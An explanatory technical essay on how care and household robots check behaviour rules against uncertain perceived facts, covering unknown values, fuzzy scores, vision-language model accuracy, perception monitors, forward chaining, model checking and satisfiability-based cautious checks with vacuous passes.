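Many robot systems use the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything not known to be true as false. This works for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed doesn't run. It is much riskier for a robot that sees only one corner of a room, because the robot could wrongly conclude that the rest of the room is empty.

In the curtains example, the result depends on which word the engineer happened to choose for the variable. With the wardrobe door blocking the camera again, the robot has no evidence either way:

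| Variable in the rule | Value without evidence | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "undressed" | false | opens the curtains |
| "dressed" | false | keeps them closed |

Choosing "dressed" makes this rule safe, but engineers can't always find a wording that is safe for every rule. If "highly distressed" is false by default, the robot will keep the curtains closed when an undressed resident is panicking and it can't see her face.

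In a simulated home example from Azran and colleagues, a robot has to take a bowl from a closed cabinet to the sink. A system that labels every fact true or false keeps planning to walk to the bowl it can't see, and never finishes. Azran's system allows for the possibility that the bowl is hidden, so it opens the cabinet first.

The usual remedy is to store a third value, "unknown". *Seeing is Believing* (2025) does this with two entries per statement, "known true" and "known false". If neither holds, the planner may choose an action that gathers information, such as looking into a cup to see whether it is empty. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) also allows only sensing and the robot's own actions to change a stored value. It treats inventory records as working guesses and never stores the planner's own assertions as facts. An action can also make a known fact unknown again. However,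 the design assumes every sensor reading is correct, so a misread image can still introduce a false fact.

Vision-language models also need a way to answer "unknown". They are trained mostly on questions that can be answered from the picture, so Azran and colleagues did not expect the model to give a probability near 0.5 when the relevant object was out of sight. They therefore let it answer "null" as well as "true" or "false". If "null" is the most likely answer, the software sets the probability to 0.5, which leaves the robot's earlier estimate unchanged.

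### Degrees of dress and distress

People disagree about what "dressed" means, so even a perfect camera wouldn't settle whether a man in trousers and no shirt is dressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* handles this by letting the user score each kind of garment. In its example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. Extra pairs of socks add nothing, and the user counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8. A shirt and trousers are enough at 0.9, but trousers and a hat total only 0.6.

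The distress score combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading can belong partly to "medium" and partly to "high". A set of rules links combinations of readings to low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The program then takes a weighted average:

*distress = sum of (weight × typical value) ÷ sum of weights*

A rule's weight is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds. In the paper's example, the weight is 0.635, which is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

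The scores partly solve the problem by turning a vague word into a number the user can inspect and change, so someone who feels exposed in a nightgown can lower its score. But a cut-off then turns each score into a yes-or-no decision. An undressed user's curtains stay closed at a distress score of 0.59 and open at 0.61. Neither cut-off reflects how often the sensors are wrong or how much harm a mistake would do. The paper works through one case but does not compare the scores with people's own reports of distress. A brisk walk, like distress, can raise a person's heart rate.

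A degree of dress is also different from a probability. Suppose the robot is sure about the trousers but only 70% sure that it sees a jumper and not bare skin. The resident's score is either 0.9 or 0.5. The average, 0.78, is the score of someone almost dressed enough, but there is a 30% chance that she is half naked. The robot needs both the user's standard for being dressed and the probability that she meets it. The scores supply the standard, but someone still has to choose a probability threshold, which is the harder choice in the curtains example.

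Graded facts would be more useful if the action were graded too. A robot could then open the curtains halfway for someone who is partly dressed. This method can't do that, because it converts each score to a yes or no before choosing an action.

### How well vision-language models judge facts

Recent tests of models mostly use questions about objects, such as whether a shelf is clear or a robot is holding a book, so the results are only a rough guide to how the same models would perform on questions about clothing or distress.

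Azran and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to supply facts to a simulated household robot. One system treated the model's most likely answers as facts, while the other kept the probabilities and looked for plans that would work in several likely situations.

| Tasks | Success with answers taken as facts | Success with probabilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% |
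| Hard | 0% | 66.7% |

In one task, a radio stood behind the robot's empty gripper, and the model classified the robot as already holding the book it had to fetch. One system treated this as fact and sent the robot toward the shelf without the book. The other system searched for a plan that would work whether or not the robot was holding the book.

The differences are large but, judging by the percentages, come from only about 15, 14 and 9 trials. On medium and hard tasks, the robot's first plan was valid equally often with both systems. The second system's advantage on these tasks probably came later, as it combined evidence from more images.

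Azran and Keren ran a larger test on two kinds of task, rearranging blocks and moving groceries between tables. Their program starts with a calibrated probability for each fact and rules out impossible combinations, such as one carton on two shelves. It then collects as many of the most likely remaining combinations as it can while a planner can still find one plan that works in all of them.

With GPT-4.1, planning from the single best guess succeeded in 16.7% of the block tasks and 70.7% of the grocery tasks. Planning for several possibilities raised the success rates to 32.6% and 80.0%. The ceiling for the grocery tasks was 95.0%, about 24 percentage points above the result from acting on the best guess. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks, but a robot using them will still have to decide what to do with an uncertain answer.

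The same study checked whether its probabilities could be trusted. When the program put between 90% and 99% of the probability on a set of combinations, the set contained the true combination that often, give or take 11 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for groceries, but not for telling a 1.3% risk of exposure from a 0.9% risk.

Small error rates also add up. In tests on two real robots, *SkillWrapper* (2025) found that a vision-language model's accuracy in classifying facts was much higher than the robots' rate of completing plans, and attributed some of the failures to a few facts the model judged poorly. One robot's model of the world had 11 facts to classify. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 11 are right only 57% of the time.

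How the evidence is presented can matter as much as which model checks it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a self-driving system's written reasoning matched the path it planned. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches found and has a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 when it received the path as raw coordinates and 0.82 when it also received the path's position relative to the lane. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, scored 0.71 with the lane information, better than Opus 5.5 without it. Much of the improvement came from no longer mistaking a bend in the road for a lane change.

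### Testing facts against one another

A false fact often conflicts with something else the robot has recorded. *RM-VLM* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent moves around a grid looking for a red object. Every object has a colour and a shape, and 58 of the 64 squares are empty. The model detects 90% of the features that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are absent.

Suppose the model reports "red" but no shape. Every red object has a shape, so either the colour is a false detection or the model missed the shape. Since most squares are empty, a false detection is much more likely, and the probability that a red object is present is only about 6%. If the model reports both "red" and "circle", that probability rises to about 84%. A system that accepted "red" as a fact would declare the task finished in both cases.

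Qu and Veres use physical rules in a similar way. When the robot is unsure what it has seen, it uses the rules to settle as many of the doubtful facts as it can. For example, a book on the table can't be Tom's if Tom's copy is at his home. Their method assumes that the robot can tell which of its perceptions are uncertain, and the robot treats the rest as known.

Turning sensor data into facts is a weak point because detectors can be confidently wrong. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) found errors in street video among the 6% of detections with the highest confidence scores. A confidence threshold would have let these errors through. The team found them with *model assertions*, short programs that raise an alarm when a model's output looks impossible or unlikely, and then checked 50 random alarms of each kind by hand.

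| What triggers the alarm | Alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|
| A vehicle disappears and quickly returns | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| A laser scanner and a camera disagree about a vehicle | 98% |

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The figures show that the alarms are trustworthy, but they don't measure how many errors the assertions miss. For example, a detector that mistakes bare skin for a jumper in every frame would trigger none of the assertions.

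A disagreement between two sensors also does not show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) addresses this with a *diagnostic graph*, which organises the results of many such tests so that a program can work out which part of the perception software has failed. In simulated driving with Baidu's Apollo software, this method outperformed simpler monitors and added almost no computation.

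### Rules about how objects move and persist

Engineers can state what they expect from perception in a formal language instead of writing a separate program for each test. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can refer to objects, the regions they occupy and moments in time. One rule in the paper requires the software to classify a new object within a second and then keep the same class until the object disappears. Others can forbid objects to "teleport" between frames, or require every box around an object to contain at least one point from the laser scanner.

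These tests don't need anyone to supply the right answers. In a sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving videos, a detector labelled someone a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the third. The rule detects the change but doesn't show which label is correct. The distinction matters because cyclists and pedestrians move differently, and software that kept reclassifying a pedestrian contributed to a fatal crash in 2018. The team also found inconsistencies in the labels people had given to objects in public driving datasets. Engineers who find the rule too strict can require the right class in four frames out of five.

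Hekmatnejad and colleagues check recordings after the event. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, check a related logic while the vehicle drives. They tested two rules in a simulator:

- If the detector is more than 80% confident in an object away from the edges of the image, the object must also have been in the previous frame, with a confidence above 70%.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

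With ten objects in view, checking each rule took less than a millisecond per frame. The time grows steeply with the number of objects. For the first rule, it rose nearly fortyfold between five and ten objects. The team measured speed, but not how many perception errors the rules caught.

Some alarms would be false. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van suddenly appears in the middle of the image, which breaks the first rule even though the detection is correct. A system that discarded every detection that broke a rule would ignore the pedestrian just when the robot needed to react.

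### Tests based on everyday knowledge

Other monitors check whether a description of a scene makes sense. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) built a *reasonableness monitor* that looks up the description's objects and actions in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It then applies rules about who or what can do which things, and writes an explanation of the result. For vehicles, they took rules from the Massachusetts driving manual.

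The monitor judged 82 of 100 scene descriptions correctly, where guessing would have got about half right. It also judged all 24 vehicle actions correctly, but these were every combination of four traffic-light states, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so a complete set of rules should get them all right.

Gilpin's lecture slides, *towards trustworthy autonomous systems*, show both the appeal and the danger of this approach. The vision software labels the same object as a vehicle, a bike and an unknown object. The monitor finds no similarity between these labels in its database, so it flags the perception as unreasonable and recommends ignoring that component. The laser scanner detects something five feet tall and moving, which the monitor accepts as an object to avoid. The car is safe in this example because a second sensor detected the object. Without that sensor,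 discarding the confused labels could lead the car to ignore a real person.

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of other drivers to infer what the cameras miss. If several cars are crossing the junction ahead, the light facing the robot car is probably red. If several cars change lane in the same place and there is no junction nearby, something is probably blocking the road. When these rules conflict with the detector's output, the system follows the rules.

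In eight simulated recordings, the detector alone found between 5% and 41% of the red lights. With the rules, it found between 21% and 99%, and overall accuracy rose by 5 to 56 percentage points. These gains are large, but the detector was very poor. The rules were about 70% to 95% accurate, even though the team scored them only where they applied, near a junction with other traffic. A more accurate detector would gain less, and the rules might override some of its correct answers.

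For stopped vehicles blocking the road, the combined system was right in every frame. But every frame contained an obstruction, so the test could not show false alarms, and there was always a group of cars whose lane changes revealed the obstruction. A harder test used animals absent from the detector's training data, and the system applied the rules only when the detector's uncertainty was high. The detector alone found none of the animals, while the combined system found 29% in one town and 33% in another, without any false alarms.

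### Objects that go out of sight

When a car drives behind a bus, the detector stops reporting it. A robot that then deletes the car from its facts repeats the closed-world mistake, because it treats "not visible" as "not there". An alternative is *abduction*, which means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation.

*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) works through an example in which a car disappears behind a bus. The tracker predicts where the car should be in the next frame, but no detection matches. The program considers possible explanations, such as a missed detection or an object in the way. It allows "hidden behind the bus" only if the car's predicted position overlaps the bus and both were visible until then. Both conditions hold, so the program pauses the car's track and records the car as hidden. When a car emerges 33 time steps later, the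 program resumes the old track instead of starting a new one.

The program chooses the explanations that best match detections to tracks while starting and ending as few tracks as possible. It can also estimate when and where a hidden car will reappear, and warn the driving software to slow down. On about 8,000 frames from KITTI, it made fewer errors overall than the same tracker without abduction:

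| Errors in tracking cars | Without abduction | With abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cars | 11,182 | 10,439 |
| Confused one car with another | 1,097 | 165 |
| Reported a car that was not there | 785 | **1,311** |

A standard measure of tracking accuracy rose from 45.7% to 50.5%. The biggest gain was in keeping track of each car's identity, which matters for any rule about a particular person or vehicle. However, there were also 526 more reports of cars that weren't there. Braking for some of these will annoy passengers, but missing a real car is usually worse, so the trade-off may be worthwhile.

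The program processed 33.9 frames a second on KITTI, fast enough for live video, but needed about four seconds per frame in an artificial test with 100 objects. It can keep track of a hidden object only if it detected the object earlier, so it would have no track for a child who was already standing behind a parked van when the car arrived.

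## Testing rules, facts and planned actions together in each cycle

Behaviour rules often refer to things that no sensor detects, such as whether a glass is about to break. The checker has to derive these from the facts the robot has obtained from its sensor data before it can test the next action. In a paper first published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in 2016, Qu and Veres describe how a robot can do both as it works.

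Their robot runs through the same cycle at a roughly fixed rate:

1. It gathers facts from its sensors and uses physical rules to settle doubtful ones where it can.
2. It simulates each available action for a short time ahead and records the predicted events, such as "the glass falls".
3. It tests the facts, the action and the predicted events against the behaviour rules.
4. It chooses among the actions that pass, using a planner or some other method outside the logic.

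The logic only filters the options, so a wrong fact can remove a good option. Qu and Veres mention a driverless vehicle that hits an obstacle because it wrongly believes that every way around it would cause more damage.

### How the rules fill in unknown values

Qu and Veres model the rules as a *Boolean evolution system*. Each variable stands for a fact, an action or a predicted event. The action under test and the facts the robot is sure of start as true or false, while doubtful facts and predicted events start as unknown. Each rule has a condition, called a *guard*, and an update that sets a variable to true or false. The checker finds every rule whose guard is true, applies all their updates at once, and repeats this with the new values until nothing changes. This is called *forward chaining*. If a guard depends on an unknown variable, the checker usually can't apply the rule until that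 variable becomes true or false.

The process can go wrong in three ways:

- Two rules fire in the same round and set a variable to opposite values.
- A rule reverses a value that the robot started with.
- A rule reverses a value that an earlier rule filled in.

Any of these makes the system *inconsistent*. The paper's first example uses only letters: "if *a*, then not *b*, and *c*" and "if not *b*, then not *c*". To make it concrete, suppose the rules are for a robot vacuum cleaner:

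- If the resident is out, then nobody is at home, and the robot vacuums.
- If nobody is at home, the robot does not vacuum.

The robot knows that the resident is out and starts with the other two values unknown.

| Round | Resident is out (*a*) | Somebody is at home (*b*) | Robot vacuums (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | **true and false** |

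In round 1, only the first rule fires, because the robot has no information yet about whether anybody is at home. That rule sets "somebody is at home" to false, so both rules fire in round 2. The first sets "robot vacuums" to true again, but the second sets it to false.

### A glass or a patch of light

The paper's main example is a household robot that sees something rolling across a table. It may be a glass, which the robot should stop before it falls, or only a moving patch of light. The robot can either stop the object with its arm or do nothing.

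The robot uses four physical rules to predict what will happen. If an object is rolling and the robot doesn't stop it, it falls, and if it falls, it breaks. If the robot stops it, it doesn't fall, and if it doesn't fall, it doesn't break. The remaining rules define two kinds of mistake. A broken object is useless, so letting it break was the wrong action. Stopping an object involves handling it, and if the robot handles a patch of light, its sensing was wrong. The robot looks for an action that avoids both kinds of mistake.

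If the robot believes only that an object is rolling, stopping it passes the check and doing nothing fails, and these results are reversed if the robot believes only that it is looking at a light effect. The difficult case is when one part of its perception indicates a rolling object, another indicates a light effect, and the robot stores both as true.

| Round | If the robot does nothing | If the robot stops the object |
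|---|---|---|
| 1 | it does not stop the object | it handles the object, which does not fall |
| 2 | the object falls | the object does not break, **but the sensing was wrong** |
| 3 | the object breaks | the object is not useless |
| 4 | the object is useless | |
| 5 | **the action was wrong** | |

Both actions fail because the two facts contradict each other. A patch of light can't also be a real object, but no rule rules out this combination, so the checker detects the problem only when it tests the actions. With one more physical rule, "if it is a light effect, then no object is rolling", the checker could report the contradiction before it considered any action.

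Qu and Veres have the robot consult more sensors. Under two extra rules, the robot withdraws "an object is rolling" or "it is a light effect" if a further sensing result doesn't support that claim. If only one claim remains, the robot can decide. The example is worked out on paper, so it shows how the method handles a contradiction but not how often a robot would face one.

### Rules that overwrite facts, and rules that never settle

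If the robot started with "an object is rolling" as true, withdrawing it reverses a starting value, which is an inconsistency under the strict definition. Qu and Veres therefore also define a relaxed version that allows reversals as long as the values eventually stop changing, but still forbids two rules from setting a variable to opposite values in the same round. A system is *stable* if its values eventually stop changing, whatever values it starts with.

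One example has six rules and four variables, *a* to *d*, with *a* known to be true at the start. The first rule makes *b* and *d* true, and the second uses those values to make *a* false. Over the next few rounds *b* becomes false and then true again, and after six rounds the values stop changing, with *a* false. If the rules are read as ordinary implications, *a* cannot be true, so a satisfiability solver would report that the starting fact contradicts them. The relaxed procedure replaces the fact with its opposite and continues.

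This is useful if *a* came from a bad camera reading, but dangerous if the reading was right and one of the rules was wrong, because the procedure doesn't compare the reliability of the sensor with that of the rule.

Some rule sets could keep the checker looping forever without settling on an action. Suppose an engineer adds two sensible-looking rules to the rolling-object example: stop the object if it will end up useless, and leave it alone if it won't. With a real glass on the table, if the robot stops the glass, it won't break and become useless, so by the second rule the robot should leave it alone. But then the glass will fall and break, so by the first rule the robot should stop it. The loop occurs because the rules choose the action from an outcome that depends on the action. A rule based on what would happen if the robot did nothing would avoid this.

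Under the strict definition, the checker can't get stuck in this way. Each round fills in at least one unknown value, reverses a value and so exposes an inconsistency, or changes nothing and ends the process. So with 30 unknown variables, the checker finishes within about 30 rounds, whereas the relaxed definition has no such limit.

The relaxed version is also sensitive to the order of updates. Qu and Veres consider a robot with little processing power that applies one rule at a time, chosen at random. The six-rule example can then cycle through the same four states until the robot picks the one rule that leads out, which it eventually will because it chooses at random. In another of their examples, the values settle when all the rules fire together, but can cycle forever when the rules fire one at a time, even if every rule that keeps becoming applicable gets its turn.

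### Searching from every starting point

Forward chaining from the current facts tests only one situation. Before the robot goes into service, an engineer also needs to know whether any other set of facts could lead to an inconsistency. The number of possible sets doubles with every known variable.

Qu and Veres use *model checking*, which builds a map of the states that a system can reach and tests a property over the whole map. Here, a state is one assignment of values to all the variables, and a step is one round of updates. When two rules disagree about a variable, the map branches into one state where the variable is true and another where it is false. With *m* unknown and *n* known variables, there are 3^*m* × 2^*n* possible states, far too many to list. The checker instead stores whole sets of states as *binary decision diagrams*, graphs of yes-or-no questions. States with some answers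 in common share parts of the graph, so a small graph can represent a very large set.

The general way to test consistency is to give the model checker a formula in temporal logic. The formula requires that no reachable state has one next state in which a variable is true and another in which it is false. Qu and Veres found a shortcut by turning this into a *reachability* problem, which asks only whether the system can ever enter a bad state:

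1. Find each pair of rules that set the same variable to opposite values.
2. Mark as bad any state in which both guards are true.
3. Explore the states that the system can reach, and stop as soon as a bad one appears.

In the vacuum-cleaner example, one rule makes the robot vacuum if the resident is out, and the other stops it if nobody is at home. A state is bad if the resident is out and nobody is at home, and the system reaches such a state after one round.

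Checking stability with the general formula means showing that every variable eventually keeps one value, which requires a separate search for each possible value. The faster method first finds the states that lead only to themselves. It then uses a single backward search to find every state from which the system can reach them, and checks whether these include all the starting states.

When the checker finds a bad state, it can also produce a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that leads there. It saves the new states from each round and traces a path back from the bad state to a starting point. Because it searches one round at a time, the first path it finds is the shortest. An engineer can use the path to repair the rules, and a robot can use it to identify which doubtful facts contributed to the problem.

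### How fast the tests ran

Qu and Veres added both shortcuts to an existing model checker, MCMAS, and compared them with the general formulas on rule sets of increasing size. These are three of their ten results, in seconds:

| Variables | Reachable states | Consistency, general formula | Consistency, shortcut | Stability, general formula | Stability, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.049 | under 0.001 | 1.884 | 0.001 |
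| 192 | 1.8 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.547 | under 0.001 | 19.766 | 0.003 |
| 352 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ | 2.242 | under 0.001 | **73.112** | **0.022** |

At 352 variables, the stability shortcut took 22 milliseconds and the general formula took 73 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long. A robot could run the shortcut many times a minute, but not the general formula.

The test rules were synthetic, though, and unusually easy for both shortcuts. Qu and Veres arranged the variables in rings of 32. Each variable copies the one before it, except the first, which takes the opposite value of the last. Every variable therefore has one rule that makes it true and one that makes it false, with opposite guards. The two rules can never fire together, so there are no bad states for the consistency shortcut to find. The values in a ring also never settle, so the stability shortcut has no settled states to work backwards from.

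A robot's real rules often combine several facts in one guard, and some of their updates do conflict, so the shortcuts would need more computation. The paper describes the consistency figure as the time to build the diagrams that mark conflicting rules, which may exclude the time to explore the reachable states. The results are good evidence that the shortcuts avoid a lot of unnecessary work, but they don't show how long checking a few hundred care rules would take.

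More recent tools apply model checking to the robot's whole control program. *AS2FM* (2025) translates programs written for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, into a form that a statistical model checker can test. This kind of checker runs the model many times at random and estimates how often a property holds. In a case study, an assembly robot had to react correctly if a block fell from its gripper. The checker estimated that the model did so with a probability of only 0.499, at 95% confidence and with an error of at most 0.01, which exposed a serious fault. AS2FM's running time grew in proportion to the size of the test grid, while that of an older tool, BehaVerify, grew exponentially. However, sampling can miss a rare failure that an exhaustive search would find.

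### What forward chaining misses

Under the strict definition, every contradiction that forward chaining finds is real. Each value it fills in follows logically from the facts and rules, so if it derives both "true" and "false" for a variable, the facts and rules can't all be true. Logicians call this property *soundness*.

Forward chaining is not *complete*, however, because it can miss contradictions. Imagine an alarm panel that glows green when the resident is at home and red when she is out. Two physical rules describe it:

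- If the resident is at home, the panel is lit.
- If the resident is not at home, the panel is lit.

The robot detects a dark panel and has no information about whether she is at home. The panel should be lit in either case, so the robot has misread it or one of the rules is wrong, perhaps because the panel is broken. But both rules' guards depend on whether she is at home, so neither rule fires and the checker reports no problem.

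A satisfiability solver finds the contradiction by trying both values of the unknown fact. It assumes that the resident is at home and deduces that the panel is lit, which contradicts the fact that it is dark. It then assumes that she is out and reaches the same conflict, so it reports that the facts and rules are unsatisfiable. Modern solvers alternate between guesses and forced deductions in this way, and they record the cause of each conflict to avoid repeating it.

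Engineers can catch some of these cases by adding each rule's *contrapositive*, an equivalent rule with the two parts swapped and negated. When the panel is dark, the contrapositives "if the panel is dark, the resident is not at home" and "if the panel is dark, the resident is at home" would both fire and contradict each other. Adding contrapositives doesn't help when the robot knows none of the relevant values. The four rules "if *x*, then *y*", "if *x*, then not *y*", "if not *x*, then *y*" and "if not *x*, then not *y*" can never all hold, but when *x* and *y* are both unknown, neither the rules nor their contrapositives fire.

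The same weakness can hide the duty to open the curtains for a highly distressed resident who asks. An engineer might write the rule about opening them as two forward-chaining rules:

- If she asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open the curtains.

With the camera covered, neither guard is true, so the robot derives no duty. If the engineer instead writes one rule, "if she asks, and is dressed or highly distressed, open the curtains", the guard is true because her distress satisfies the "or". The two versions require the robot to open the curtains in the same situations, but forward chaining gives different results when the camera is covered.

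Sebastiani (2025) analyses this difference in *Entailment vs. Verification for Partial-assignment Satisfiability and Enumeration*. A set of known values *verifies* a formula if filling them in is enough to simplify it to "true". It *entails* the formula if the formula is true for every choice of the remaining values. Entailment gives the same answer for formulas with the same meaning, while verification can depend on how they are written. Verification is much faster because it takes only polynomial time in the size of the formula, while testing entailment is coNP-complete. Sebastiani notes that in practice the known values often simplify a formula so much that little remains to be tested. That should help a robot that knows most of its facts.

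### The cautious check as one query

A *cautious check* passes an action only if the action breaks no behaviour rule under any physically possible combination of the undecided facts. A satisfiability solver can test this with one query. Let *F* stand for the facts the robot has decided, *P* for the physical rules, *A* for the planned action and *B* for the behaviour rules.

The action is safe if *B* holds in every case where *F*, *P* and *A* all hold. It is therefore unsafe if there is at least one case where *F*, *P* and *A* hold and *B* does not. So the checker gives the solver this formula:

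*F and P and A and not B*

The check leaves the undecided facts free, so the solver can assign them any values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no physically possible combination of values breaks a rule, and the action passes. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns a case in which the action breaks a rule. *ABD* (2026), a study of reasoning with exceptions and incomplete information, uses the same encoding. It negates the statements to be proved, leaves the unknown facts free, and treats an unsatisfiable result as proof that the statements hold whatever values those facts take.

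Suppose the only behaviour rule bans opening the curtains while the resident is undressed, and the robot doesn't know whether she is dressed. If it plans to open them, the formula is satisfiable with "undressed" true, so the check fails and the counterexample shows which fact the robot needs to find out. If it plans to keep them closed, it can't break the rule whether or not she is dressed, so the plan passes.

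Two details of the encoding are easy to get wrong. "Not *B*" means that the action breaks at least one behaviour rule, not that it breaks all of them. The description of the action must also include what the robot will not do. If the rules require an explanation whenever the curtains stay closed, and the plan doesn't specify whether the robot will explain, the solver can treat "the robot explains" as false, and the check will then reject a good plan.

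A cautious check can also reject every option. Under the full curtains rule, suppose the resident asks the robot to open the curtains and is not highly distressed, but the robot does not know whether she is dressed. Opening them would break the rule if she is undressed, and keeping them closed would break it if she is dressed, so neither action passes until the robot finds out which.

People can also create this kind of deadlock deliberately. Qu and Veres imagine someone who orders a robot to kill another person and threatens suicide if it refuses. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, so both obeying and refusing appear to break the law. Qu and Veres suggest a higher-level rule that frees the robot from conditions people communicate to it if those conditions make its logic contradictory.

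### When contradictory facts make everything look safe

The cautious check fails dangerously when *F* and *P* contradict each other. Adding *A* and "not *B*" can't remove the contradiction, so the formula is unsatisfiable for every action, and every action passes.

Suppose the camera and the smartwatch again place the resident in two rooms at once. The recorded facts also include that she is undressed, and the proposed action is to open the curtains. The solver searches for a case in which the facts and physical rules hold and the robot breaks the curtains rule. It finds none, because the facts and physical rules can't all hold together. The checker therefore approves the action, and it would approve handing a hot drink to a sleeping person for the same reason. This is called a *vacuous* pass.

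The checker therefore has to test whether *F* and *P* are consistent before it considers any action. It should also test them together with *A*, because a physically impossible action produces a vacuous pass even when *F* and *P* are consistent. If the robot's gripper is empty and, under a physical rule, it can hand over only what it is holding, the plan "hand over the cup" can't be carried out, so the checker finds no rule that it would break.

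Forward chaining isn't enough for this preliminary test because it would miss the contradiction about the alarm panel. The safest approach is to run two solver queries for each action, one to check whether the robot can keep the behaviour rules and another to check whether it can break any of them.

| Can *F*, *P*, *A* and *B* all hold? | Can *F*, *P*, *A* and not *B* all hold? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
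| yes | no | the action is safe in every possible case |
| yes | yes | safety depends on an undecided fact |
| no | yes | the action is certain to break a rule |
| no | no | **the facts, physical rules and action contradict one another** |

A checker that made only the second query would mistake the last row for a pass. Both queries are also needed to tell the other three rows apart. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains a language model to use a logic solver, gives an example of the error that can result from making only one query. The premises are that a rental deposit is at least $2,000 and that Tom will rent the property only if the deposit is below $1,500. An untrained model checked that it was possible for Tom not to rent and concluded that the answer was uncertain. The trained model also checked whether it was possible for him to rent, found that it wasn't, and correctly concluded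 that he would not.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy, already make all four distinctions. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* lists the possible outcomes. "Valid", "satisfiable" and "invalid" closely match the first three rows of the table. "Impossible" covers contradictory premises or rules, such as a policy that gives vacation days to all employees and also to none. A robot's checker should treat this outcome as a fault that needs attention and should not take it as permission to act.

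Vacuous passes also occur in software verification, where experts write the assumptions. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a search function specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. When a program calls it with positions 0 and 1, no such position exists, so the guarantee is contradictory. The verification tool Dafny then proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 has an entry equal to 45, and by default gives no warning.

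Tomb and Joshi detect such proofs with *unsatisfiable cores*. When a solver finds that a set of statements is unsatisfiable, it can also list a core, which is a group of those statements that is enough to produce the contradiction. If the claim to be proved is not in the core, the assumptions alone contradict one another. They tested the method on a large collection of industrial code, where it added only a modest amount of computation.

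A robot's checker could use cores in the same way. If "not *B*" is missing from the core, the pass is vacuous. If the core includes "not *B*", the facts could still contradict each other, because solvers don't usually return the smallest possible core, and there may be several. Checking the core is an extra safeguard that takes little computation, but the separate consistency test is more reliable.

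### One query or a million cases

A simpler way to run a cautious check is to try every combination of the undecided facts. With *k* undecided facts there are 2^*k* combinations. Five facts give only 32, which a short program can test, but 20 facts give 1,048,576. At one millisecond per combination, checking 20 facts would take about 17 minutes for a single action and nearly three hours for ten candidate actions.

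The single query covers the same cases, but the solver doesn't need to check them one by one. Suppose "undressed" is one of the 20 undecided facts and the robot plans to open the curtains. Once the solver sets "undressed" to false, no combination of the other 19 facts can break the rule about undressed residents, so it can dismiss all 524,288 of those combinations for that rule in one step. The hardest inputs can still take exponential time, but a robot's rules usually have enough structure for the solver to discard large groups of cases.

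Competitions between solvers give some idea of what they can now handle. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* describes the 2026 rules for its main category: 300 to 600 problems, with 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for each. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group in Karlsruhe that took part, reports these results:

| Category | Time limit per problem | Problems solved by the winner |
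|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

Organisers choose the problems to challenge the best solvers, so a robot's everyday checks should be far easier. The results show that extra processors can compensate for a shorter time limit. But a home robot can't carry 800 cores, and even 200 seconds is too long when a glass is rolling towards the edge of a table.

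Entrants in the main category must also supply a certificate for each answer, which a separate program can check. Certificates are especially relevant to cautious checks, where an action passes if the solver finds no solution. Anyone can verify a satisfiable result by filling in the values the solver returns, but a bug that wrongly produced a "no solution" result would let an unsafe action pass. Certificates guard against this, though they slow the solver somewhat. SAtRes entered a version of its solver that checked its proofs as it ran, and it performed significantly worse than the group's main entry.

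Timings from checkers closer to robotics are more encouraging. *GARV* (2026) timed RoboGuard, which checks sequences of robot actions against safety rules. Across 28 cases, checks took an average of 0.54 milliseconds for the original plans and 0.69 milliseconds after another program added missing steps to most of them. The plans were short, averaging 1.21 actions before the additions and 2.86 after. The timings also exclude the time to build the checker.

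That preparation can take up most of a solver's running time. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested several solvers for a richer logic that can describe categories of things and the relationships between them. On seven small tasks with up to 150 consistency checks each, the solvers took between 0.5 and 4.8 seconds per task, almost all of it spent starting up and reading the input. A robot can avoid most of this delay by keeping the solver running and sending it only the facts that have changed.

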